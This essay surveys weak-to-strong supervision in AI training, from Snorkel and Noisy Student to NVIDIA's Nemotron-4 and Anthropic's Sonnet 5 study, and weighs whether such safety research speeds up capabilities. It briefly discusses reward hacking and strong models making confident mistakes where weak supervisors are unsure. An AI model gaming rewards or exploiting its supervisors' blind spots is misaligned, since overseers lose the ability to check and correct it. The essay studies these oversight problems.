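The comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it could keep trying until the audit score rose, and the researchers reported its best attempt. Anthropic's production training also has to prevent problems beyond these ten. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can itself encourage reward hacking.

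The winning dataset contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure uses around 36 million. By comparison, the published pipeline for Tülu 3, an open model, used about 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

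Sonnet 5 chose what Opus would learn from, whereas the student in OpenAI's 2023 experiments learned directly from the weak supervisor's guesses. The audit showed which of Sonnet 5's choices worked, but a model also performed this outside check. In the study's audits of small open models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and judged the responses. If it did the same in the Opus audit, an older Claude model was scoring the data that Sonnet 5 had made for the slightly stronger Opus.

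## Which practices came before the safety research, and which reports cite it?

Anthropic's experiments with Claude came directly out of research on weak supervision. Developers were already using many of the practices in production pipelines when Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published their experiments in December 2023, so those practices can't have come from that research. The idea that a model can do better than the source of its training labels is older still. But at least one developer, NVIDIA, has credited the OpenAI research for part of its training method.

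### Combining labels from unreliable sources

By 2017, researchers at Stanford had built *Snorkel*, a system for training models on labels known to be unreliable (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017). Experts write short rules instead of labelling examples by hand. If the task is to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease, one rule might check whether the word "causes" appears between the two names. It labels the pair true if the chemical comes first and false if the disease does, and gives no label if the word isn't there. Databases, crowd workers and classifiers too weak for the task can also supply labels.

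These sources often disagree, and Snorkel estimates how accurate each one is from the pattern of agreement. A simplified case shows how this can work without a single correct label. Suppose three sources each answer every yes-or-no question, are right more often than not, and make their mistakes independently. Let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which sources 1 and 2 agree, minus 1, and define c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. The accuracy of source 1, a₁, then satisfies:

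(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, the values of c are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The right-hand side is 0.64, so source 1 must be right 90% of the time.

Ratner and colleagues then trained more powerful models on the combined labels, so that they could handle examples no rule covered. On average, these models came within 3.60% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets. The experts still needed a small set of correct labels while developing their rules, but the training labels came from the unreliable sources.

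Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning and cite 2017 work by Ratner and colleagues, presumably this paper. Their version is harder in one respect, because with only one supervisor they can't estimate its accuracy from disagreements between supervisors. They also point out that a weak model's mistakes are harder to deal with than random ones because they depend on the example.

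### Students that outperform their teachers

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found that students could make fewer mistakes than teachers with exactly the same design, in both image recognition and language modelling. Distillation is usually used to compress a large model into a small one. Here, each student started from random parameters and learned to predict both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. Repeating the process for several generations brought further gains, which eventually levelled off.

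One possible explanation is that the teacher's confidence affects how much the student learns from each example. When the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, an ordinary correct label pushes that probability up with a strength of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If the target is instead the teacher's probability, the push is 0.35 when the teacher is 95% sure of the right answer but only 0.05 when it is 65% sure, so an ambiguous photograph has little effect. The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers may also help by showing which categories resemble one another.

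Furlanello and colleagues also trained students whose design differed from their teachers', and concluded that "weak masters can still improve performance of students". The students learned from correct labels as well as from the weak teachers.

A year later, a team at Google used a small teacher to train a much larger student. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, describe four steps:

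1. They trained a teacher on labelled photographs.
2. The teacher labelled a large collection of other photographs.
3. They trained a student at least as large as the teacher on both sets, while distorting the photographs and randomly switching off parts of the network.
4. The student became the next teacher, and they repeated the process.

The first teacher had 66 million parameters and its student had 480 million. The teacher labelled clean photographs, and the student had to give the same labels for distorted versions. The researchers credited this harder task with helping the student outperform its teacher. They called the approach "knowledge expansion", in contrast to distillation.

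A network with 66M parameters, trained only on the labelled photographs, was right 85.0% of the time, and one with 480M was right 85.5% of the time. After three rounds, the 480M student reached 88.4%, so the method contributed 2.9 points of the improvement and the larger network only 0.5. The teacher was smaller than the student only in the first round, because the 480M student from each round labelled the photographs for the next.

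The measure that OpenAI later used, performance gap recovered, doesn't fit these results. It equals 1 when the student matches the strong ceiling. If that ceiling is the 480M network trained on labelled photographs, the value here is (88.4 − 85.0) / (85.5 − 85.0), or 6.8. The student could go far beyond the ceiling because it learned from 81 million additional photographs as well as the correct labels.

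Xie and colleagues also used a small model, EfficientNet-B0, the smallest in its family, to select training data. It sorted about 300 million photographs into categories. They kept those it labelled with a confidence above 0.3, up to 130,000 per category, and duplicated some to fill the smaller categories. OpenAI later filtered text for GPT-3 in a similar way, and Olmo 3's training data similarly repeated high-scoring pages.

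### What the OpenAI team said was new

Burns and colleagues cite both the born-again networks and Noisy Student as cases where the student is at least as capable as the teacher. They list several differences from their own experiments:

| | Born-again networks | Noisy Student | OpenAI's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student compared with teacher | Same size | Up to 7 times larger | Up to millions of times more pretraining compute |
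| Student before training | Random parameters | Random parameters | Pretrained |
| Does the student learn from correct labels? | Yes | Yes | No |

A student that starts from random parameters has to learn the whole task from the labels, whereas OpenAI's students could draw on their pretraining. The OpenAI team hoped for a gain comparable to going from a "3rd grade-level" supervisor to a "12th grade-level" student.

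The OpenAI team also expected many older methods to carry over to their problem, and one already had, since their confidence loss resembles a technique that Grandvalet and Bengio published in 2004. A developer who wanted a student to surpass its teacher therefore had plenty of earlier work to draw on. The team mainly added a new purpose for such training, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman systems.

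### NVIDIA's iterative weak-to-strong alignment

The clearest case of a developer adopting the research is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which appeared in June 2024, six months after the OpenAI paper. NVIDIA describes a method called "Iterative Weak-to-Strong Alignment" and writes that weak-to-strong generalization inspired it, citing Burns and colleagues. The method was meant to settle which model should write the fine-tuning data, and how to improve that writer over time:

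1. NVIDIA chose Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open chat model from the French company Mistral, to generate conversations and pairs of better and worse answers.
2. It trained an unfinished version of its own 340B model on this data, while pretraining of the 340B model continued.
3. The resulting chat model outperformed Mixtral, so it took over as the writer.
4. NVIDIA used the new data to train a later version of the 340B model, and went on to further rounds.

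Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, roughly a seventh as many as the model it helped train. But NVIDIA defines "weak" and "strong" by scores on a range of benchmarks, regardless of size. In the second round, a 340B model generated training data for another 340B model. It counted as weaker because it came from an earlier stage of pretraining and had been trained on poorer data. Noisy Student had earlier done the same, using a small teacher in the first round and a full-sized one afterwards.

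NVIDIA first used Mixtral to create prompts. It gathered 3,000 general topics, 12,000 Python keywords and 17,000 mathematics keywords, partly by prompting Mixtral for them, then used Mixtral to write questions and tasks about them. Many of the first questions were too short, so NVIDIA also used Mixtral to make them more specific.

For the conversations, one model played both the user and the assistant over three turns. NVIDIA found it had to give the simulated user an explicit personality, and removed polite phrases such as "thank you" to make its messages more realistic. NVIDIA also added prompts from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Mixtral's answers to these scored lower for helpfulness than its answers to the synthetic prompts, which suggests real users ask harder questions.

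Models generated more than 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. People contributed only about 20,000 annotated examples, half for fine-tuning and half as comparisons for training the reward model and the policy.

The finished Nemotron model was competitive with the best open models of the time. It scored 54.2 on Arena-Hard, against 36.4 for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model that generated the first training data. In a comparison with a late-2023 version of GPT-4, human raters preferred Nemotron's answers 28% of the time and GPT-4's 25%, and called the rest ties. NVIDIA concluded that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model".

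### A strong judge for the weak writer

Much of the 340B model's supervision came from a reward model built from the 340B model itself, rather than from a weaker model. NVIDIA replaced the last layer with one that rates answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then trained this reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples. It scored 92.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, higher than any other model at the time. NVIDIA used it to score the synthetic conversations and discarded those below a threshold.

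The reward model also replaced a general-purpose language model in choosing between answers. In the early rounds, the language model compared each pair in both orders, and NVIDIA kept the pair only if the two verdicts agreed. When chat answers were hard to tell apart, this kind of judge was right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 87% for the reward model. NVIDIA instead used an answer key for mathematics problems with known answers, and a program for instructions that a program can check.

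In the last stages of training, the policy learned how much better one answer was, as well as which was better. NVIDIA called the method reward-aware preference optimization. It compares two quantities for each pair of answers:

a = β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]

b = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Here y₁ is the better answer to prompt x and y₂ is the worse one. The ratio π/π₀ measures how much more likely the policy has become to give an answer since this stage began. So a is how far training has shifted the policy towards the better answer, and b is the difference between the reward model's scores. The loss measures how far apart they are:

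loss = σ(b) × log(σ(b)/σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) × log((1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)))

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. If the better answer scores one point higher, b is 1. The loss is then 0.11 when a is 0, falls to zero when a reaches 1, and rises to 0.27 when a is 3. Direct preference optimization, by contrast, keeps rewarding the policy for widening the gap, even when the worse answer is nearly as good. NVIDIA ran three rounds of the new method, which raised the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 61.7% to 79.9%.

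OpenAI's student models learned only from a weaker model's label for each example. The 340B model instead imitated whole conversations written by Mixtral, and it also learned from a judge model of its own size that had learned from people.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) notes this second difference, that the OpenAI team didn't study how well a student generates text. In its experiments, a stronger model trained on a weak model's choices between answers did as well as one trained on human feedback, and sometimes better. When the weak model disagreed with people, nearly half of the answers it chose had a higher "gold" reward than the ones people chose. These findings make weak feedback look more promising than OpenAI's reward-modelling results did, as long as the gold reward can be trusted over people's choices.

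### Did the weak writer make a difference?

NVIDIA's report gives scores after each stage of training. For example, fine-tuning on code raised the score on one programming test from 57.3 to 70.7. The results don't compare data written by different models, so they don't show how much Mixtral contributed.

Isolating the writer's effect would require training the same model on data from different writers, but NVIDIA changed the writer and the model together:

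| | Data written by Mixtral | Data written by the first 340B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 340B checkpoint | First round | No result reported |
| Later 340B checkpoint | No result reported | Second round |

NVIDIA attributes the progress between rounds to both a better base model and better data, which is plausible. Scores for all four combinations of base model and data would make it easy to work out how much each contributed. Without them, we can't rule out that the later checkpoint would have done nearly as well on Mixtral's data.

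Comparing the students with their teachers doesn't settle the question either. Before NVIDIA fine-tuned it, the first 340B checkpoint already outperformed Mixtral's pretrained version. Its advantage after fine-tuning could therefore come mostly from its pretraining, as the theory of weak-to-strong generalization would predict. Nobody fine-tuned the same checkpoint on ideal conversations, so there is also no strong ceiling to compare it with.

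### What other developers cite

Meta trained Llama 3 over several rounds at about the same time, using answers written by earlier versions of the model to train later ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't cite the OpenAI paper. Its alphabetical reference list goes from Broder to Cai, with no entry for Burns. DeepSeek used an older model to write some of the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* doesn't cite the OpenAI paper either, and its references go from Bisk to Chen.

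Both developers credit earlier work. Meta traces its Wikipedia-based quality filter to the first LLaMA paper, from early 2023. It names a DeepSeek project as a precedent for its code and mathematics filters, and research by Blakeney and colleagues as a precedent for testing small datasets on a half-trained model. All three sources are work on improving models, and Meta did not need safety research to arrive at these methods.

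DeepSeek did credit a different kind of safety research. For questions without a checkable answer, it had DeepSeek-V3 vote on the quality of answers and used the votes as feedback. It calls this constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 in which a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek-V3 was both the judge and the model being trained, so this isn't a case of a weaker model supervising a stronger one, but it does show an open-weight developer naming a safety paper whose method it used.

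For on-policy distillation, *DeepSeek-V4* credits Gu and colleagues (2024) and Lu and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). These citations fit DeepSeek's method, since its specialist teachers weren't weak supervisors.

NVIDIA has continued to use weaker models without always connecting them to the safety research. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* names the models and source datasets in describing the pretraining data that smaller Qwen3 models helped produce, but does not mention weak-to-strong generalization there. One of these datasets consists of questions about moral situations, for which a 235B Qwen3 model wrote out the reasoning. The overview of Ultra's post-training lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation from more than ten teachers, but no stage called weak-to-strong alignment.

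These examples are too few to show how often developers cite the research, but they do show that a developer can use the practice without citing it. Meta and NVIDIA both trained models in rounds on older models' output, and only NVIDIA cited the OpenAI paper for this practice.

### What a citation can and can't establish

NVIDIA's citation is good evidence that its team knew of the OpenAI research and saw a connection. The timing also fits, because Mistral released Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in the same week of December 2023 that the OpenAI paper appeared, so NVIDIA can't have used that model to write its first round of training data much before then.

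It is harder to say what NVIDIA would have done without the OpenAI paper. NVIDIA credits other projects for many parts of its pipeline. Its prompt generation follows UltraChat and CAMEL, both from 2023, and its method for creating programming exercises builds on Self-Instruct, from 2022. Meta's rounds of training suggest that a developer could arrive at a similar loop without the paper, or at least without citing it.

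Evidence of influence would be stronger if NVIDIA had used something specific to the research, but it doesn't report using the confidence loss or measuring the performance gap recovered. Its loop resembles OpenAI's bootstrapping, in which each student labels data for the next, but it resembles Noisy Student just as closely. The OpenAI paper may have given NVIDIA the idea, some confidence that it would work, or only a name for something NVIDIA had already planned.

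A missing citation also doesn't show that a paper had no influence. Developers don't cite every paper that influenced them, especially when a technique seems obvious in retrospect, and a system card that says almost nothing about training is unlikely to credit anyone for the method. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Jan Hendrik Kirchner was an author of both the 2023 OpenAI paper and the 2026 Anthropic study in which Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. If Anthropic used something similar in a future product, its own staff would be the link to the earlier research, whether or not a public document mentioned it.

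A practice can't have come from research published after it, so dates can rule out an origin in the safety research more conclusively than citations can. The table gives the earliest clear example of each practice covered here, though older ones may exist. "None known" means only that no developer's report is known to credit the 2023 paper for that practice.

| Practice | Earliest clear example | Before December 2023? | Developer's report crediting the 2023 paper |
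|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on labels from weaker sources | Snorkel (2017) | Yes | None known |
| A smaller model labels data for a larger one | Noisy Student (2019) | Yes | None known |
| A small model selects training data | Noisy Student (2019) for images, GPT-3 (2020) for text | Yes | None known |
| A small reward model trains a larger policy | InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | None known |
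| Small trial models choose the data mixture | DoReMi (2023) | Yes | None known |
| An older chat model judges pretraining text | Llama 3 (April 2024) | No | None known |
| Weaker chat models write fine-tuning data over several rounds | Nemotron-4 340B (June 2024) | No, though parts of the method are older | Nemotron-4 340B |
| A large model learns from a small model's reinforcement learning | Research experiments only | No | None known |

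## What does industry practice imply for alignment and for the side effects of safety research?

Most of these practices are older than OpenAI's 2023 experiments, but people may draw two conclusions from their resemblance to that research. The reassuring one is that people should be able to align AI systems more capable than themselves, since weaker models already help train stronger ones. The worrying one is that developers can use published safety research on getting good results from cheap supervision to build more capable models sooner.

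### The case that weak supervision already works

OpenAI trained a 175B policy with a 6B reward model, DeepSeek-V3 surpassed the older model that wrote some of its training examples, and Claude Sonnet 5 generated data that improved the behavior of an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. In all three cases, the model being trained was not held to the limits of the model that helped train it.

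Some of the best experimental support comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained small models, with 125M and 0.5B parameters, on part of a set of human preference labels. The small models then picked the better answer in the remaining pairs, and the researchers used these choices to train larger models with up to 7B parameters. They gave each pair a weight that depends on how sure the small model was:

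weight = 2 × (σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer) − 0.5)

If the small model scores both answers equally, the weight is 0 and the pair has no effect on training. A difference of one point gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of three points gives 0.91.

With human labels for only 20% of the data, this method outperformed ordinary training on human labels for all of it. That may be because people often disagree about close pairs, while the small model is most confident about the clear ones. However, a separate reward model did the scoring, and each result comes from a single training run.

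If the finding holds up, it is good news for anyone who pays for human labels. It is weaker evidence about cases where people can't provide good labels, because even 20% of the main dataset is about 34,000 human judgments.

### Where the correct answers come from

Published pipelines usually supplement the weaker model with human judgments or automated tests. People ranked the answers used to train InstructGPT's reward model, NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron-4 learned from 10,000 human-annotated examples, and Meta ran unit tests on the code that Llama 3 wrote. But people supervising a system far more capable than themselves might have no dependable answers to give the weak model.

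They could instead label only the tasks they can judge and hope that what the strong model learns carries over to the tasks they can't. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a much milder change, from one set of preference labels to another.

The researchers used three datasets about which answer is more helpful and three about which is less harmful. For each dataset, a small reward model with 1B or 1.7B parameters learned from the original labels on half the examples, then labelled the other half to train an 8B student. They tested the student on new examples from the same dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind, which had different prompts, answers and annotators.

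The table shows how far a Llama student outperformed its weak supervisor, in percentage points, after training on a dataset called HelpSteer3:

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Weak labels with OpenAI's confidence loss | −2.1 | +8.1 | +7.6 |
| ANCHOR | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

ANCHOR is the researchers' own method. It penalizes the student for moving its internal representations away from those it had after pretraining:

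loss = error on weak labels + λ × average squared distance from the pretrained representations

The results fit the theory that a strong student's advantage comes mainly from pretraining, since protecting what it learned there helped. But ANCHOR doesn't always work. A Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points lower than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

Le and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their conclusion that success on familiar data can hide failure elsewhere, at least when students are compared with their weak supervisors. In the 24 tests on unfamiliar data, students trained on weak labels alone outperformed their supervisors 22 times. The average gain across all 24 tests was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on familiar data.

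These students compare less well with the strong ceiling, falling short of it by an average of 1.0 point on familiar data and 6.4 points on unfamiliar data. However, the researchers attribute only 1.15 of those 6.4 points to the weak labels. Most of the shortfall would have remained even if the students had learned from correct labels, because the preferences in one dataset imperfectly predict those in another.

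For a developer, this is mainly a reason to collect varied data. It is a more serious problem for supervising superhuman systems, because nobody can collect reliable labels for the tasks that matter most. The experiment also involved a very small difference in ability. Judging by the published scores, a large model trained on correct labels would have outperformed the weak supervisors by 0.1 to 5.3 points on familiar data. The gap between people and a superhuman system could be far wider.

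### Why it matters that developers can measure the result

The confidence loss in the table lowered the student's score on HelpSteer3 but greatly improved it on the other two datasets. A developer who could test only on HelpSteer3 would have rejected a method that worked well elsewhere. Le and colleagues could measure this difference because all three datasets had labels they could treat as correct.

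Developers depend on checking results throughout training. Meta added tests after finding that its 405B model did not improve when trained on its own programming answers, and the dataset Anthropic reported for Sonnet 5 was the best of more than 50 attempts. This kind of selection makes weak supervision look more dependable than it would if developers had to use their first attempt without knowing how well it had worked.

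The OpenAI experiments had the same advantage. Burns and colleagues compared their students with the correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later. They list as an open question whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's errors without correct labels. Li and Cai later proved that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell whether to trust the student or its supervisor, which suggests that reliable estimates won't be possible in general.

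*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks nobody can evaluate as, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization". It suggests training a model by one method and checking it by another. For example, developers could train a model with supervision from people assisted by AI, then evaluate it with a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods. If the two disagree, developers know that something is wrong, but the two could also agree while making the same mistake.

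Burns and colleagues write that aligning superhuman models in high-stakes settings will require an extremely high degree of trust, which good benchmark results alone can't provide. Commercial pipelines have a lower standard to meet, because a chatbot that is better on average is worth releasing even if its reward model made many mistakes. With a very capable system, one serious mistake could outweigh many good answers.

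### Confident mistakes where the supervisor is unsure

Some mistakes would be especially hard for a supervisor to catch. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong about which of two answers is better and the weak model is unsure. They calculated a model's confidence in the right choice from the probabilities it gives to the two texts:

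confidence = σ(average log-probability per token of the better answer − the same average for the worse answer)

A value of 0.5 means the model has no preference. The researchers counted a mistake if the strong model's confidence in the right choice was below 0.25 and the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75.

They split each of two preference datasets into three equal parts. The weak model learned from human labels on the first part and then labelled the second part for the strong model. The third part, with human labels, was the test. Each model learned either by fine-tuning on preferred answers or by reinforcement learning, which gave four pipelines. The table shows what share of the strong model's mistakes were of this confident kind:

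| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Osooli and colleagues call these mistakes "blind-spot deception", but nothing in the experiment shows the strong model trying to deceive anyone. The percentages are shares of mistakes, so they don't show how often the model was wrong overall.

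The paper proposes an early warning sign, which is how much the strong model's confidence varies across examples. The share was higher when confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight results. Part of this relationship follows from the definition, because a model whose confidence always stays near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the standard deviation of this confidence was about 0.30 in the pipeline with the highest share and about 0.12 in the two pipelines where the strong model was fine-tuned.

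The experiment can't show that weak labels caused the confident mistakes, because it didn't include a strong model trained on human labels for comparison. Osooli and colleagues also call their analysis exploratory because it covers only eight results and one family of models. The more useful finding is how much the results varied. When the strong model was trained by reinforcement learning, the weak model trained the same way led to more confident mistakes on one dataset and fewer on the other. A developer couldn't have used these results to choose the safer pipeline in advance, and would have needed human labels to identify it.

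### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

People also make different mistakes than small language models do. A person may be impressed by a confident tone, or miss a flaw in a long proof because they are tired. A future model could learn to predict these mistakes too, a problem Burns and colleagues call imitation saliency.

A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the problem to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student usually ends up knowing the correct spellings, because the typos follow no pattern the student can learn. A much more capable student, given enough examples, might learn to predict the typos as well. By this argument, weak-to-strong generalization should eventually fail as the gap between student and supervisor grows.

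The post adds that the breakdown could come sooner if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text from the weak model. Pretraining data like this is becoming more common in production. Qwen3 was trained on trillions of tokens generated by Qwen2.5 models, and about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens came at least partly from other models. A new model may therefore be better at imitating an older one than the students in OpenAI's experiments were.

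Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether such differences matter by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models. The children would make human mistakes, and adults could still tell whether the model's answers were right. This would be a closer test of the reassuring conclusion than any production pipeline. Developers built those pipelines to make better products and had no reason to remove the human labels, tests and answer keys that help them work.

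### The case that publishing raises capabilities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use "capabilities externalities" to mean gains in general ability that are a side effect of safety work. One of their examples is training language models on human preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so learning what users prefer can make a model more generally capable. They recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on both general ability and safety, and show that the method improves the balance between them.

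Weak-to-strong generalization is hard to assess in this way because the two measurements are often the same. In OpenAI's chess experiments, for example, success meant the student solved more puzzles. The method is meant to bring out abilities the model already has, so in the usual setup it gives the model no more than training on correct labels would. But correct labels can be expensive, and for some tasks they don't exist. A method that works without them would make a model more useful, whether or not it also made the model safer.

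The strongest argument against publishing is that every developer could use such a method, including those with little interest in safety. Afzali and colleagues' results suggest it might save a lot of money, since a 125M-parameter annotator costs almost nothing to run compared with hiring people. Researchers at ByteDance and Microsoft have already used the term "weak-to-strong" for methods intended to improve reinforcement learning on small models.

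Anthropic says that if its AI agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many fields, it could use those methods to train the agents on tasks that are hard to grade, such as planning a research project. Anthropic wants this for alignment research, which it says often involves less clearly defined problems than capabilities research does. But an agent that got better at planning research could presumably plan capabilities research too, so the benefit would be hard to confine to safety.

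*What just happened?*, an essay about the past decade of AI safety, argues that alignment researchers played a "major role" in advancing the frontier of capabilities, and that the distinction between the two kinds of research has lost most of its meaning as a result. The 2025 forum post asks whether weak-to-strong generalization is alignment or capabilities research. It concludes that the method is relevant to alignment because people can't provide accurate labels for human values, but that solving it wouldn't necessarily solve alignment.

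### How much did RLHF speed things up?

The most detailed argument about these side effects concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Paul Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI as a step towards aligning more capable systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he argues that capabilities progress from safety research is probably "a small part of total progress". He reasons that safety researchers are a small share of the field, that they aren't trying to speed it up, and that adding people to a crowded area brings diminishing returns.

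One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter said that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that ChatGPT's success affected capabilities research about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant for ordinary users and made it easy for many people to try, and that people hadn't appreciated how good language models already were. Christiano thought that training ChatGPT on good example conversations instead would have had a very similar effect.

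To try to settle the question, the two sides compared two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, released shortly before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. It had trained the previous version, text-davinci-002, on answers that people rated highly. Christiano thought the difference between the models was real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the models might also have had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

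Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to it, or 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic thought the harm was greater, because much of the extra money would go directly towards building such systems. All of these figures are guesses, and nobody has found a way to check them.

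### Why weak-to-strong research may have had less effect

There is much less evidence that weak-to-strong research sped up capabilities than there is for RLHF. EleutherAI, a group that studies open models, reproduced the basic effect on 21 language datasets with a 0.5B Qwen supervisor and an 8B Llama student. It also tried several changes to the training, but the results were mostly negative, and only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of helping consistently.

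Wen and colleagues tried only one method in Anthropic's production system, and it produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. A co-author of the OpenAI paper told the writer of the 2025 forum post that they had not been working on the method because it sometimes fails. A developer looking for a quick improvement would have found little to copy in these results.

Developers also had strong commercial reasons to use cheap supervision before anyone published safety research about it. OpenAI chose a 6B reward model partly to save computation, and Meta filtered web text with an 82M classifier because it had trillions of tokens to sort. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that side effects on general capabilities aren't a very large worry because AI companies are "already trying so hard" to improve them.

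The same writer argues that researchers can still make a large difference to narrower abilities. For example, someone who speaks Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, could make language models much better at discussing ethics in Ainu but could do little to improve how they discuss it in English. Safety researchers could similarly concentrate on abilities that developers neglect. Weak-to-strong research on judgments about honesty or harm fits this description, but research on mathematics and programming fits it less well because developers already work intensively on them.

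### When usefulness is the point

Others see commercial usefulness as a benefit. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave argues that safety techniques need to be effective enough to give developers a competitive advantage. Companies in several countries now build frontier models, and "we're only as safe as the least safe model", so a technique that only careful companies adopt leaves much of the risk.

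This conflicts with the more cautious part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, which is to avoid improving general capabilities where possible. A technique that gives its user a competitive advantage often does so by making the model more capable. Whether to publish it then depends on whether the safety benefit or the extra capability spreads faster, which could differ between techniques. For example, a better way to detect dishonest answers might spread mostly safety, but a cheaper way to train programming agents probably wouldn't.

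Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would only have delayed some of the progress. People would have underestimated language models until someone used the technique, and then caught up more abruptly. A commenter objected that it would be better still if people decided not to rush forward at that point. Christiano's argument assumes that they would rush, which looks realistic given how companies behaved after ChatGPT, but it means the benefit of publishing depends on other people acting recklessly.

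### Would it have happened anyway?

The size of any side effect depends on whether and when the developer would have done the same thing without the paper. If the developer would have done it at the same time, the paper didn't speed anything up, even if the developer cited it prominently. If the developer would have taken six months longer, the paper sped up one part of the pipeline by six months.

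Internal plans that predate a safety paper would count against the idea that it influenced a developer's training practice, and so would other developers arriving at the same practice independently. Evidence of influence would include the developer using a detail that only the paper provided, or abandoning another approach soon after reading it. Estimating the size of the effect would also require comparing final models trained with and without the practice.

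OpenAI's 2023 experiments contributed nothing to InstructGPT's small reward model, which OpenAI had already described in 2022.

But the answer is different for safety research in general. RLHF came partly from Christiano and others who wanted to align future systems. Without their work, OpenAI might not have had a reward model to shrink in 2022. Christiano thought it had become increasingly certain that someone would develop RLHF. The critic replied that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up an RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT appeared, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. This is fairly good evidence that safety researchers made RLHF arrive earlier, though it doesn't show how much earlier.

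The effect of the 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues on Nemotron-4 340B is harder to judge. NVIDIA credited the paper, which came out early enough that it could have influenced the model. But NVIDIA might have used the same approach without it, since Meta trained its models in similar rounds, and NVIDIA needed a large amount of fine-tuning data and had an open model that could write it.

Suppose that, without the paper, there was a 70% chance that NVIDIA would have done the same thing at the same time and a 30% chance that it would have taken four months longer. The paper would then have sped up one part of one company's pipeline by an expected 1.2 months (0.3 × 4). These probabilities are invented, and only people at NVIDIA could supply better ones. Even a much larger delay would have had a limited effect on the industry because NVIDIA was not the leading developer of language models, and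 nobody has measured how much the weaker model's data improved the result.

The same reasoning reduces the credit safety researchers can take. As another commenter told Christiano, if developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, the research did little good as well as little harm. The reply was that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". For weak-to-strong research, doing things differently may matter more than doing them sooner. Developers would have kept using small models to save money, but they had much less reason to find out when a strong model copies its supervisor's mistakes. People would need to know that before relying on weak supervision for work they can't check.
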